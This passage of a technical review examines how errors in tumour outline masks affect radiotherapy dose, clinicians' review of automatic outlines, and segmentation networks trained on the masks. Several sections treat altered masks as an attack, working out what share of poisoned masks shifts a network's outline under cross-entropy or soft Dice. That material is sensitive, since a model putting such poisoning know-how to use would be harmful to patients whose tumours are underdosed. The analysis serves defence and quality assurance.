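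Treating the larger outline instead changed organ doses little, with median differences of up to 2.4%, though individual differences reached 17%. The study shows that a plan can pass all its checks while missing tissue that another reasonable outline would include, because the checks use the planner's own outline. It does not establish which outline was right in each patient.

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) made a treatment plan for a reference outline of the whole prostate, agreed by three experts, and measured the dose it gave inside other outlines. In one patient, an edited automatic outline matched the reference less well than a manual one (Dice 0.79 against 0.84) but appeared to receive more radiation. The dose covering 95% of its planning volume was 65.1 Gy, compared with 62.0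 Gy for the manual outline. The automatic outlines were too small in the middle of the prostate, and a smaller outline is easier to cover with radiation.

The researchers made a new plan for each outline, and every plan met the hospital's criteria. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a planner can usually cover whatever outline they are given. A better test is to plan on the doubtful outline and measure the dose inside an independent one, as the head and neck study did.

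Other studies found little effect. In *The impact of contour variation on tumour control probability in anal cancer*, nine Australian centres outlined the same patient, and the modelled chance of controlling the tumour did not differ significantly between their plans. The differences grew when the model assumed more cancer cells or a lower dose. All nine centres followed one protocol and kept within its limits for minor deviations, so the result is weak evidence about larger errors. *Dosimetric impact of physician style variations in contouring CTV* (2021) simulated how different physicians would outline the target after prostate surgery. Doses to healthy organs varied, but all the important measures except the maximum dose stayed within clinical limits.

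*Challenges for Quality Assurance of Target Volume Delineation in Clinical Trials* describes a review by Vinod that found 25 studies of how outline differences affect dose. Thirteen looked at differences in target outlines, and three of those found no significant effect on how well the dose covered the target. Ten also measured the effect on healthy organs, and eight found a significant effect.

A small missed area can matter because curing a tumour usually means killing every cancer cell in it. If treatment leaves an average of n surviving cells, the chance that none survives is about e⁻ⁿ. Suppose n is 0.1 when the whole tumour gets the full dose, which gives a 90% chance of control. Suppose also that each session kills half the remaining cells, and that 1% of the tumour misses the equivalent of ten sessions. Each cell in that 1% is then about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) more likely to survive, which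 raises n to about 1.1 and cuts the chance of control to 33%.

*An extended dose–volume model in high dose‐rate brachytherapy* reports that Tomé and Fowler reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Underdosing 1% of the planning volume had a large effect, even when 80% of the volume received 10% extra dose. These calculations are most relevant to missed parts of the tumour itself, because tissue in the outer margins may contain few cancer cells or none.

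Patients' outcomes also tend to be worse when treatment departs from a trial's rules. *Inter-clinician delineation variation for a new highly-conformal flank target volume in children* cites a large trial in advanced head and neck cancer. Two years after treatment, the cancer was under control in and around its original site in 54% of patients whose treatment had major deviations, compared with 78% of the others. A meta-analysis by Ohri and colleagues, cited in *Quality of radiotherapy reporting in randomized controlled trials of prostate cancer*, found that deviations occurred in 8% to 71% of cases, depending on the trial, and were associated with a 74% higher rate of death.

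These deviations were not randomly assigned. Hospitals that break the rules more often may also give worse care in other ways, and some tumours may be both harder to plan treatment for and harder to cure. Many of the deviations also have nothing to do with outlines. The closest evidence on outlines comes from a 1999 study of 174 patients with medulloblastoma, a brain cancer that mostly affects children. *Automated Extraction of Dose/Volume Statistics for Radiotherapy-Treatment-Plan Evaluation in Clinical-Trial Quality Assurance* reports that relapse was strongly linked to the number of major errors in the target.

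Major errors can be much larger than a millimetre or two. In SCALOP, a pancreatic cancer trial, one clinician's outline missed the tumour entirely and three others missed more than half of it, according to *Comparison of investigator-delineated gross tumour volumes and quality assurance in pancreatic cancer*. The outcome studies are good evidence that large target errors are dangerous, but they cannot be used to set a safe limit for small ones.

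### Measuring response and planning surgery

Under RECIST, the usual criteria for judging how solid tumours respond to treatment, a 30% fall in the summed diameters of the measured tumours counts as a partial response. A rise of at least 20% and 5 mm from the smallest previous total counts as progression.

If a model makes the same error on both scans, the error partly cancels, but it can still change a borderline result. Suppose a patient's only measured tumour grows from 28 mm to 33 mm, an 18% rise that falls short of progression. A model that draws every edge 2 mm too far in would measure 24 mm and 29 mm, a 21% rise that counts as progression, and the patient might stop a treatment that was still controlling the disease. The problem is bigger if a person measured the first scan and the model measures the second, since an unchanged 30 mm tumour would seem to have shrunk to 26 mm.

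If a tumour lies 1 mm from an artery, an outline that is 2 mm too small shows a 3 mm gap and could make surgery look safer than it is. Surgeons can still change the plan when they see the tissue, and a pathologist can later check the cut edge for cancer cells, but radiotherapy has no equivalent check on the tissue.

### Would a clinician correct the error?

When clinicians review an automatic outline before treatment, the outline can influence their judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. According to *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), automation bias is especially relevant to outlining because the outline already looks complete and plausible to the reviewer.

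*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. Thirteen physicians corrected bladder cancer target outlines that software had transferred from one scan to another, and they could see the original scan and its outline alongside. The researchers chose 13 stretches of boundary where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm, and used nearby landmarks such as bone to work out where the edge should be.

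The physicians did notice the larger errors, making a bigger correction to the worse outline in 119 of 169 comparisons. But in 151 comparisons (89%), the outline that started out worse was still worse afterwards. On average, 70% of the original error remained, ranging from 43% for the most effective physician to all of it for the least effective. More experienced physicians did only moderately better.

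Combining all the physicians' corrections into one consensus outline still left 62% of the error. Extra reviewers may therefore help less than expected if they all start from the same wrong outline.

Some of the remaining errors affected the dose. With a 3 mm safety margin, 23% of the missed pieces of target received an effective dose below 95% of the prescription. A 7 mm margin cut this to 8%. The missed pieces were small, with a median of 1.4% of the target's volume. The study took place at one hospital and used boundaries chosen because the algorithms disagreed about them. The target also included suspected spread, which has no visible edge, so physicians may be better at correcting the outline of a clearly visible tumour.

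Arjmandi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the prostate. The automatic outlines had an average Dice score of 0.74 against the reference. After two oncologists edited them, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.80, but the same oncologists had scored 0.85 and 0.83 when drawing from scratch. Agreement between the two was 0.78 when they drew from scratch and 0.89 when they edited the same automatic outlines, so editing made them more consistent with each other but less accurate. The researchers point out that the oncologists may have deliberately accepted outlines they considered good enough, which would leave the outlines just as wrong but might call for a different remedy.

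Experiments with planted errors more closely resemble an attack, but they mostly involve healthy organs. In *OSAIRIS*, Constantinou, Hoole and Wong (2025) added errors to organ outlines drawn by software. Clinicians removed 72% of the errors from the head and neck outlines and 81% from the prostate model's outlines. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, all four physicists who checked finished outlines failed to notice that some CT slices were missing.

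Clinicians may also edit less as they get used to a system. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation*, followed 1,255 patients over 18 months. The share of organ outlines that staff left unchanged rose from 21.5% to 40%. Part of this rise had good causes, since the hospital had brought its drawing rules into line with the software and staff had stopped making edits that would not affect treatment. Mason and colleagues suspect that automation bias also contributed but could not separate its effect from that of these changes.

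Staff may edit automatic outlines more once they are shown that their editing has declined. Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, in *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, found that staff edited 13 of 14 organs less in routine use than when the hospital first tested the system. In the ten days after the researchers showed staff these results, one radiographer's final outlines differed much more from the automatic ones, with the average surface Dice between them falling from 0.95 to 0.66.

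Not every study finds a bias. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, oncologists judged whether outlines of pelvic organs and lymph nodes were acceptable. Across 96 pairs of judgements, acceptance rates for edited automatic outlines and manual ones differed by no more than chance could explain. But a yes-or-no judgement can miss a shift of a few millimetres, particularly in a sample this small.

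Even a reviewer who notices a difference in an outline may not know whether it matters. In *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations* (2025), seven specialists predicted how 54 changes to glioblastoma target outlines would affect doses to healthy organs. They often disagreed, and they rated 46% of the harmless changes as harmful. Software may do better. In *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor* (2024), Kamath, Mercado Auf der Maur and colleagues built a model that predicts dose directly from an outline. On 54 altered outlines, it judged the effect on dose more accurately than three radiation oncologists. The model could help reviewers find the errors that matter most, provided that the outline it uses for comparison is correct.

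Errors that survive review can also enter later models' training masks. If reviewers left 70% of a 5 mm error, as the bladder physicians did on average, the approved mask would still be off by 3.5 mm. If a new model learned that error in full and reviewers again left 70% of it, about 2.5 mm would remain after the second round.

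## Why models learn consistent boundary errors and average out scattered ones

The effect of a false outline on a model depends largely on the masks of similar tumours. Training mostly cancels out errors in those masks that go in different directions, but if most of the masks are wrong in the same way, the model learns the error as if it were the true boundary.

An annotator who draws every edge 2 mm too far in makes a consistent error across cases, while one with an unsteady hand makes scattered errors. *Label noise in segmentation networks* (Vorontsov and Kadoury, 2021) tested this distinction on brain tumour masks.

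Ordinary annotation errors are often partly consistent. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) found that errors in blood vessel masks varied with the vessel's direction, size and brightness. *U-Net based particle localization in granular experiments* (2026) describes a physics experiment in which several people marked the same particles. Some always erred in the same direction, by up to 0.7 pixels, but the direction differed from person to person. One person's consistent error can therefore become part of the scatter when a project pools many people's work.

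### What cross-entropy teaches a network

Suppose ten training tumours look alike to the network around a certain voxel, and seven of their ten masks mark that voxel as tumour. The network has to give the voxel the same probability, q, in all ten cases. Cross-entropy pushes the score up or down in proportion to the gap between q and the label, so seven masks push it up by 1 − q each and three push it down by q each. These pushes balance when:

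7(1 − q) = 3q, so q = 0.7

The ideal output for a voxel is therefore the share of similar masks that include it, counting true and false masks equally. Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias of soft Dice*, derive this result for a perfect network with unlimited data. Lux, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond scalar losses*, reach it by the balancing argument above.

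With a threshold of 0.5, the model includes a voxel in the outline only if more than half of the similar masks include it. Along any line that crosses the tumour's edge, the model therefore places the edge at the median of the positions the annotators chose.

### How scattered and consistent errors change the probabilities

Suppose annotators place an edge correctly on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The first row of the table shows the ideal network's output near the true edge. The second row shows its output when, in addition to this scatter, every annotator's edge is shifted 2 mm inward.

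| Position relative to the true edge | 4 mm inside | 2 mm inside | At the edge | 2 mm outside | 4 mm outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors only | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Scattered errors and a 2 mm inward shift | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.02 | <0.01 |

Scattered errors blur the predicted probabilities but leave the 50% contour on the true edge, while the consistent shift moves the contour inward by the full 2 mm. Nothing in the masks indicates that the true edge lies elsewhere, so more data with the same shift would only increase the network's confidence in the wrong edge.

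*Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (Nordström, Hult and Maki, 2023) proves a more general version of the first result. If random distortions do not shift the mask on average, the ideal probability map is the true mask blurred by a bell-shaped filter.

They also showed that scattered errors distort outlines even without a preferred direction, because blurring rounds off corners, fills holes and removes thin parts. In their noise model, a spherical tumour disappears completely once the standard deviation of the errors exceeds about 65% of the tumour's radius, because even its centre then has a probability below 0.5 of being labelled as tumour. For a tumour 6 mm across, that is a standard deviation of about 2 mm.

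Models trained on outlines with scattered errors may still retain information about the true boundary, even when they segment poorly. With the strongest scatter tested, models trained with cross-entropy had an average Dice score of only 0.14 on the oesophagus, a thin tube. Replacing the 0.5 threshold with one calculated for each image raised the score to 0.35.

### When only some of the masks are false

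Suppose every mask includes the whole tumour, but an attacker adds a shell of surrounding healthy tissue to a fraction p of the masks. If the scans contain no clue to which masks were altered, an ideal network trained with cross-entropy gives the shell a tumour probability of p. With a threshold of one half, the predicted outline stays correct when p is below one half and includes the whole shell when p is above it.

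Similarly, if the shell is tumour and the attacker removes it from a share p of the masks, its predicted probability of being tumour falls to 1 − p. The model then excludes the shell from its outline once p exceeds one half.

The effect of false masks depends on their share among the cases the network cannot tell apart. If all the false masks come from one scanner whose images look different, a small share of the whole dataset may be a majority of that scanner's cases.

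### Why soft Dice has a different threshold

Soft Dice loss rewards overlap, so its tipping point is not always one half. Let D be the Dice score of an outline compared with the average of all the masks. Adding a small region of volume v, which a share m of the masks include, adds 2mv to the top of the Dice fraction (twice the overlap) and v to the bottom (the sum of the two sizes). The score rises if 2m is greater than D, so the region is worth including when:

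m > D/2

For the best possible outline, D is the highest attainable Dice score. In *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice*, Nordström, Maki and colleagues (2023) proved that the ideal solution for soft Dice follows this rule, giving voxels above the threshold a probability of 1 and those below it a probability of 0.

Now suppose the shell has half the volume of the core. Setting the core's volume to 1, the average mask has a volume of 1 + 0.5p, and there are two outlines to compare:

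Core only: D = 2 / (2 + 0.5p)

Core and shell: D = 2(1 + 0.5p) / (2.5 + 0.5p)

When the attacker has added the shell to 40% of the masks, the core alone scores 0.909 and the larger outline scores 0.889. At 50%, the scores are reversed. If p is the fraction of masks altered, the scores are equal when 0.5p² + 2p = 1, which gives p = √6 − 2, or about 0.45. Both outlines then score about 0.899, and half of that score equals p, consistent with the rule.

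If the attacker removes a shell of real tumour from a fraction p of the masks, the probability that the shell is labelled as tumour is 1 − p. The model leaves the shell out of its predicted outline when 1 − p falls below 0.45, so the attacker has to alter about 55% of the masks. Soft Dice therefore makes it slightly easier to enlarge an outline than to shrink one.

If the shell's volume is μ times the core's, the tipping point p for adding the shell satisfies μp² + 2p = 1. The table gives the tipping points for a shell 2 mm thick, assuming all tumours in the dataset are spheres of the same size.

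| Core diameter | Shell volume ÷ core volume | Share needed to add the shell | Share needed to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mm | 0.21 | 48% | 52% |
| 30 mm | 0.46 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 mm | 1.74 | 38% | 62% |

The gap is widest for small tumours, where a 2 mm shell is large compared with the core. In the extreme case, the attacker deletes whole tumours, leaving no core. An ideal network trained with soft Dice would then keep marking these tumours until every mask was blank, whereas one trained with cross-entropy would stop once more than half the masks were blank.

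Developers usually add the two losses together, which puts the ideal tipping point somewhere between those of the separate losses. For the shell with half the core's volume, the combined tipping point is between 45% and 50% for adding the shell and between 50% and 55% for removing it.

### Loss calculated per image or per batch

These figures assume that the software calculates one Dice score over the whole dataset, but in practice it calculates the loss on one image or a small batch at a time. Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues (2022), in *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels*, explain that averaging the masks first gives the same result as averaging separate Dice scores only if the masks' volume does not vary. Adding a shell to some of the masks makes their volume vary.

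With one image at a time, an outline that matches the mask scores 1. One that wrongly includes or omits the shell scores 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The average scores are then:

Core only: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.8

Core and shell: (1 − p) × 0.8 + p × 1

These are equal at exactly p = 0.5 for a shell of any size. Bertels and colleagues found this tipping point numerically. For batches of two images, the same calculation puts the tipping point for adding the shell at about 47%. So the asymmetry between adding and removing tissue is small or absent when batches are small and the whole shell is either present or missing.

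Honest uncertainty has a different effect because annotators may disagree about each side of a tumour independently. When Bertels and colleagues divided the uncertain area into 4 or 16 independent pieces, the tipping point fell below one half even with one image at a time. It fell further with more pieces or a larger uncertain area.

### Volume bias

The ideal soft Dice outline includes voxels whose tumour probability exceeds half the best attainable Dice score. Since a Dice score cannot exceed 1, this threshold is at most 50%. The outline therefore includes every voxel that a 50% threshold on cross-entropy probabilities would include, and sometimes more. Nordström and colleagues proved in 2022 that its volume is never smaller than that of the cross-entropy outline.

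The cross-entropy and soft Dice outlines can both differ greatly in volume from the average mask. If the masks fill 10% of the image on average, the cross-entropy outline could enclose 0% to 20% of the image, and the soft Dice outline 1% to 100%. These are the exact mathematical limits, but only very unusual patterns of disagreement between the masks would reach them.

Bertels and colleagues measured the bias on four tasks. With their largest network, the soft Dice outlines were larger on average than the thresholded cross-entropy outlines in all four, as the theory predicts. For brain tumours, the soft Dice outlines were too small by an average of 3.9 ml and the cross-entropy outlines by 8.9 ml. In one of two stroke datasets, where the scans were much more ambiguous, the soft Dice outlines were 6.4 ml too large and the cross-entropy outlines 6.2 ml too small.

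The bias was much larger in a very simple model that classified each brain tumour voxel from its brightness values alone. Its outlines were 257 ml too large on average when it was trained with soft Dice, and 96 ml too small when it was trained with cross-entropy. When a model cannot separate tumour from healthy tissue well, more voxels are uncertain, so the choice of threshold matters more. The loss function can therefore make outlines too large or too small on average even when nobody has tampered with the masks.

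### Honest disagreement removes the sharp tipping point

The one-half rule assumes that the true masks all agree exactly, and that the false ones do too. Real annotators disagree, so a minority of false masks can move the outline. The table shows how far the 50% contour moves under cross-entropy if an attacker shifts the edge inward by 2 mm in some of the masks.

| Share of masks altered | No honest scatter | Scatter of 0.5 mm | Scatter of 2 mm |
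|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 mm | 0.07 mm | 0.18 mm |
| 30% | 0 mm | 0.28 mm | 0.57 mm |
| 50% | Tipping point | 1.00 mm | 1.00 mm |
| 70% | 2 mm | 1.72 mm | 1.43 mm |
| 100% | 2 mm | 2 mm | 2 mm |

If honest annotators typically differ by as much as the attacker's shift, the predicted outline moves almost in proportion to the poisoned share. The sharp threshold appears only when the shift is much larger than those differences. A network that cannot locate the edge precisely should also make the threshold less sharp, because it treats voxels at slightly different distances from the edge alike.

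An experiment on photographs of faces shows this kind of gradual change. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) shrank a growing share of the masks of women's faces and trained a U-Net with cross-entropy plus Dice loss. They compared its confident predictions for those faces with the original masks. With a quarter of the masks shrunk, the net missing area was 0.5% of the combined area of prediction and mask. It rose to 5.9% with half of them shrunk, 14.7% with three quarters and 18.0% with all. Most of the increase came between a quarter and three quarters, so the one-half rule is a fair guide to where the effect becomes large, but it does not mark a safe limit.

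### Small groups and memorised cases

Unlike an ideal network with unlimited similar cases to learn from, a real one may have only a few examples of a rare tumour. If an attacker alters 40% of a dataset's masks at random, a group of 100 similar cases has a less than 2% chance of containing more false masks than correct ones, but a group of ten has about a 17% chance. The network's predicted outline could therefore change for some rare tumours even though most masks in the dataset are correct.

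Scattered errors also cancel less well in small groups. With unintentional scatter of 2 mm, the median edge of 100 similar masks would typically be off by about 0.25 mm, compared with about 0.5 mm for 25 masks.

A large network can also memorise individual training scans. In *Adaptive Early-Learning Correction for Segmentation from Noisy Annotations* (2021), Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a U-Net on chest CT scans with errors in the organ masks. Early in training, the network correctly outlined many of the mislabelled areas, but later it reproduced the wrong labels on the same scans. The timing of this shift differed between organs. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) found the same two phases in whole-image classification and proved that they occur even in simple linear models.

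Memorisation breaks the majority vote because a network that recognises a particular scan can give it a different output from similar scans. A single false mask can then determine the output for that scan. The effect on a new patient's scan is less predictable and depends on which training scans that scan resembles. Stopping training early may limit the damage from scattered errors, but it should help much less when most masks contain the same error, because that error is then part of the main pattern in the data.

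Vorontsov and Kadoury's experiments may make scattered errors look safer than they are. In most of their tests, they generated new errors each time the network went through the training set, so it never had a fixed false mask to memorise. A real dataset contains the same false masks throughout training.

### When the image contradicts the mask

A model can learn a consistent error even when the scan shows a clear edge. If every mask ends 2 mm inside that edge, the network can learn to use the edge as a reference and place its own boundary 2 mm inside it.

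Errors without such a landmark seem harder to learn. When Vorontsov and Kadoury removed the left half of every tumour from the training masks, Dice scores fell by only 5% to 8%. A network that learned the error perfectly would mark half of each tumour and score 0.67 against the full mask, a loss of about a third.

The half-of-best-Dice rule may explain this result, since their networks used soft Dice loss. If a network could not distinguish the left half of a tumour from the right, every tumour voxel would have a 0.5 probability of being labelled as tumour. Marking the whole tumour would give a Dice score of 0.67 against the altered masks, so the threshold would be half of that, or 0.33. Since 0.5 is above the threshold, the ideal network would still mark the whole tumour. Real networks can partly distinguish left from right, which would explain why the scores fell at all.

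Training may also end before the model reaches the ideal solution. According to Lux and colleagues, soft Dice loss pushes a voxel's score with a strength proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the voxel's current predicted probability. The push is about 25 times weaker at q = 0.99 than at q = 0.5, whether or not the output is correct. A network that becomes confident early may therefore be slow to change, even if a different outline would have a lower loss.

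### Probabilities can change before the outline does

With cross-entropy, a minority of false masks can change the probabilities without visibly changing the outline. If an attacker adds the shell to 30% of the masks, the ideal probability for the shell rises from 0 to 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 still excludes the shell, but a hospital that lowered the threshold to 0.25 to avoid missing tumour would include all of it.

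Some software could also estimate a tumour's volume by adding up the probabilities of all its voxels. Bertels and colleagues recommend this for models trained with cross-entropy because it gives the correct average volume when the masks are right. But even a small share of masks that wrongly include the shell raises the estimate, and the error grows in proportion to that share. If the shell has half the core's volume and appears in 30% of the masks, the estimate is 15% too high.

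Training with soft Dice can hide this early change because it pushes predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1. In breast X-rays, Lux and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with how often the voxels were labelled as a mass. The largest gap between the two averaged 0.32 for models trained with soft Dice and 0.19 for those trained with cross-entropy.

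## What altered masks did to trained models in experiments

Researchers have tested these ideas by altering the masks in a training set, training a model on them and scoring it against unaltered masks. Consistent errors usually did much more damage than scattered ones, although scattered errors sometimes did harm too. Small studies of brain tumours and livers established this pattern between 2018 and 2021. Later work extended it to other networks and organs, and to mistakes made by real annotators.

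A model's score is more informative when compared with how closely the altered masks match the originals. If the altered masks have an average Dice score of 0.80 against the originals, a model that also scores about 0.80 may have learned the errors, while one that scores 0.90 has averaged many of them out. The comparison is rough because even a model trained on perfect masks makes some errors.

### Random errors at the boundary

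Vorontsov and Kadoury distorted every tumour mask in their training set. They used MRI slices from BraTS 2017, of which 7,729 contained a tumour. For each mask, they moved the nine points of a 3 × 3 grid by random amounts and warped the mask to match. Typical movements of 2 pixels made no measurable difference to the trained models. Movements of 20 pixels, which the researchers considered unrealistically large, lowered Dice scores by only 4% to 6%.

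Warping had no effect even when only about 1% of the patients had masks. This is surprising, since scattered errors should cancel out less well in a small group. It probably happened because the researchers warped each mask differently on every pass through the data, so the network could average many versions of it.

An earlier experiment was less reassuring. Heller, Dean and Papanikolopoulos (2018), in *Imperfect Segmentation Labels*, altered liver masks on CT scans in three ways. "Natural" errors moved points on the outline towards or away from its centre, "choppy" errors moved the ends of each row of the mask separately to leave a jagged edge, and random errors switched the labels of voxels anywhere in the scan. The researchers set each type of error at three strengths and trained three networks on every version, five times each. These are the results for U-Net, which scored 0.913 when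 trained on the original masks:

| Altered masks' Dice score against the originals | Natural errors | Choppy errors | Random voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.912 |
| 0.90 | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.921 |
| 0.85 | 0.752 | 0.806 | 0.918 |

Randomly switching voxel labels did not harm U-Net, but this is also the least realistic test, because annotators make most of their mistakes at the boundary. Both kinds of boundary error lowered the score considerably, including the random movements, which averaged zero. The other two networks, SegNet and FCN32, gave similar results.

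The natural errors may have included an unintended consistent bias as well as random scatter. At the highest strength, U-Net scored 0.752, well below the 0.85 of the masks it was trained on, which is hard to explain if the errors cancelled out. Heller and colleagues suggest that the jagged edges were still centred on the true outline while the natural ones were not. One possible cause is that joining a limited number of points with straight lines cuts off the curved parts of an outline, which would make most masks slightly too small.

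### Masks shifted to one side

In a second test, Vorontsov and Kadoury moved every training mask by the same number of pixels. A 5-pixel shift lowered Dice scores by about 10%, more than the most extreme random warping did. A 30-pixel shift lowered them by about 53% for three of the four models.

These losses are close to what an exact copy of the shift would cause. For a round tumour 50 pixels across, shifting the outline by 5 pixels lowers the Dice score by 13%, and shifting it by 30 pixels lowers it by 72%. Real tumours vary in size, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests the models learned most of the shift.

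The fourth model, GenSeg, lost only 27% of its score at 30 pixels. Besides learning from masks, GenSeg learns to turn images with tumours into healthy-looking ones and back. To do this, it has to work out which parts of an image are tumour without using the masks. False masks don't affect this second source of training, but it only partly protected the model.

### Shrunken and enlarged masks

Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa (2019) give the most detailed early figures on tumour size in *Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation*. They used MRI scans of 285 glioma patients from BraTS 2018 and trained a small U-Net with soft Dice loss. In one version of the training masks they removed layers of pixels from the tumour's edge, in another they added layers, and in a third they chose at random whether to remove or add layers in each slice. The table shows the scores on unaltered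 test masks at the strongest setting.

| Training masks | Dice score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.872 | 0.902 | 0.863 |
| Randomly shrunken or enlarged | 0.868 | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Enlarged | 0.853 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| Shrunken | 0.836 | 0.944 | 0.772 |

Shrinking the masks lowered the Dice score by only 0.036, which a developer might attribute to ordinary variation between training runs. But recall fell from 0.863 to 0.772, so the share of tumour the model missed rose from about 14% to 23%. Precision rose because a smaller outline includes less healthy tissue, and this partly offset the effect of the lower recall on the Dice score.

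The changes to the masks were also fairly small. The researchers' sampling formula implies that about a third of the slices kept their original masks even at the strongest setting, and that the edge moved by an average of about 1.3 mm. As the earlier examples of radiotherapy margins showed, an error of this size can affect treatment without looking obviously wrong.

The network did not copy the errors exactly. Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa also calculated the Dice score of a hypothetical model that reproduced the altered masks, including their variation from slice to slice. The real network scored about 6% higher for both shrunken and enlarged masks, and about 8% higher for random ones. A network that learns the typical error but not the variation around it would produce such a gap.

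*From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used much larger errors than the earlier experiments. The researchers altered the breast tumour masks for 568 ultrasound images, trained a U-Net on them with cross-entropy loss, and tested it on another 243 images. They made three versions of the altered masks. In the first two, they changed the outlines irregularly, mostly shrinking the tumours in one version and mostly enlarging them in the other. In the third, they shrank or enlarged each mask evenly on all sides.

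| Training masks | Altered masks' Dice score against the originals | U-Net's Dice score on unaltered test masks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.900 |
| Shrunken | 0.615 | 0.581 |
| Enlarged | 0.749 | 0.730 |
| Mixed | 0.793 | 0.795 |

In every case, the model scored almost the same as the masks it was trained on. If the shrunken masks lay entirely inside the originals, they covered about 44% of each tumour's area, and the model trained on them evidently marked a similarly small area.

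Newer networks did little better when trained on the 568 shrunken masks. A U-Net whose first half was a transformer, a more recent type of network, scored 0.606. The Medical SAM Adapter, which adapts a large general-purpose image model to medical scans, scored 0.634. The plain U-Net scored 0.836 when Wang and colleagues trained it on only an eighth of the images, about 70, with their original masks.

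The mixed masks lowered the Dice score by 0.105, compared with 0.004 in the 2019 experiment, even though their errors went in both directions. This seems to contradict the averaging theory, but the difference probably lies in how the errors were distributed. In 2019, most edges moved by a pixel or less, so the typical mask was close to correct. Wang and colleagues moved every edge a substantial distance either in or out. Voxels between the two false edges were labelled as tumour in about half of the masks, so the training data contained almost no information about where in this band the edge should be.

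The same researchers trained a 3D U-Net on altered masks for 296 brain tumour scans. It scored 0.692 with shrunken masks and 0.756 with enlarged ones, well below the masks' own scores of 0.860 and 0.895. They give no score for this network with the original masks, so it is unclear exactly how much the errors lowered its score. A training method designed to tolerate false masks scored 0.815 and 0.827 on the same data, which suggests that at least part of the shortfall came from how the plain U-Net learned from the altered masks.

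For thin structures, an error of one voxel can be serious. In *Guidelines for Cerebrovascular Segmentation* (2024), Rougé, Conze and colleagues shrank or enlarged masks of the brain's blood vessels by one voxel, about half a millimetre within a slice. They trained their model on a few annotated scans and many without masks. With one annotated scan, its Dice score was 0.63 using the original mask, 0.52 using the enlarged one and 0.48 using the shrunken one. Adding more scans with the same error slightly widened the gap rather than closing it, as the theory predicts.

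### Correcting the error through the loss function

Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa also tried to cancel a consistent error by giving the loss function an opposite preference. They replaced soft Dice with a more general score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

When β is 1, this is the Dice score. A lower β gives more weight to precision, so the network is penalised more for marking healthy tissue as tumour, and a higher β gives more weight to recall, so it is penalised more for missing tumour.

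The researchers tested β values from 0 to 0.8 on enlarged masks. At the three strongest settings, a β of 0.2 gave a Dice score on unaltered test masks about 1.5 percent higher than ordinary soft Dice did. They thought the correction was unlikely to restore the full performance of a model trained on correct masks. Lowering β made the model worse when the masks had not been enlarged.

The correction works by changing the threshold in the half-of-best-Dice rule from the previous section. With F_β, a region is worth including when the share of masks that contain it exceeds F_β / (1 + β²), where F_β is the best attainable score. For β = 1, this threshold is half the best Dice score, as before. For β = 0.2, it is about 96% of the best F_β score, so the network leaves out any region that a sizeable minority of the masks exclude.

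Suppose an attacker has added a shell of healthy tissue to 70% of the masks, and the shell has half the volume of the tumour inside it. The two possible outlines score as follows:

| Outline | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour only | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Tumour and shell | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Ordinary soft Dice favours the false outline, while β = 0.2 favours the true one.

If the shell is instead real tumour and the attacker has removed it from 30% of the masks, 70% of the masks again include it, so the scores are the same as before. With ordinary soft Dice, the network would keep the shell and the attack would fail. Setting β = 0.2 to correct the masks would make the network leave the shell out, and the attack would succeed.

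A developer therefore has to know whether the masks are too large or too small before choosing β, and cannot tell from the altered masks alone. Independent masks could show this, but a developer who has enough of them may do better to train on them directly. The correction also depends on the error varying between masks, as it did in the 2019 experiment, where the amount of enlargement differed from slice to slice. If every mask included the same false margin around the tumour, no value of β above zero would remove it.

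### Missing pieces and mismatched scans

Vorontsov and Kadoury compared three ways of cutting an average of half of each tumour's area from the masks. Removing the left half every time reduced accuracy the most, though only modestly. Cutting out a large rectangle at a random position reduced it less. When the rectangle's size also varied, so that some masks stayed almost whole, the models lost no measurable accuracy. Since all three methods removed about the same amount of tumour, the difference came from how consistently they removed the same part.

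Missing structures also did less harm than misplaced edges in the blood vessel study. Rougé and colleagues deleted increasing numbers of small outer vessels from the masks. The mildest deletions made no significant difference. The two heavier levels lowered the model's Dice score by 0.08 and 0.12 with two annotated scans, and by 0.05 and 0.09 with five. Extra annotated scans helped because the deletions varied between scans, but they had not helped with the one-voxel boundary errors.

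The researchers conclude that annotators should prioritise precise edges over marking every vessel. This advice may not suit tumours. Small vessels take up little volume, so a model can miss many of them with little loss in Dice score. It can also miss a small second tumour with little loss, but that could matter more to the patient than a slightly misplaced edge on the main tumour.

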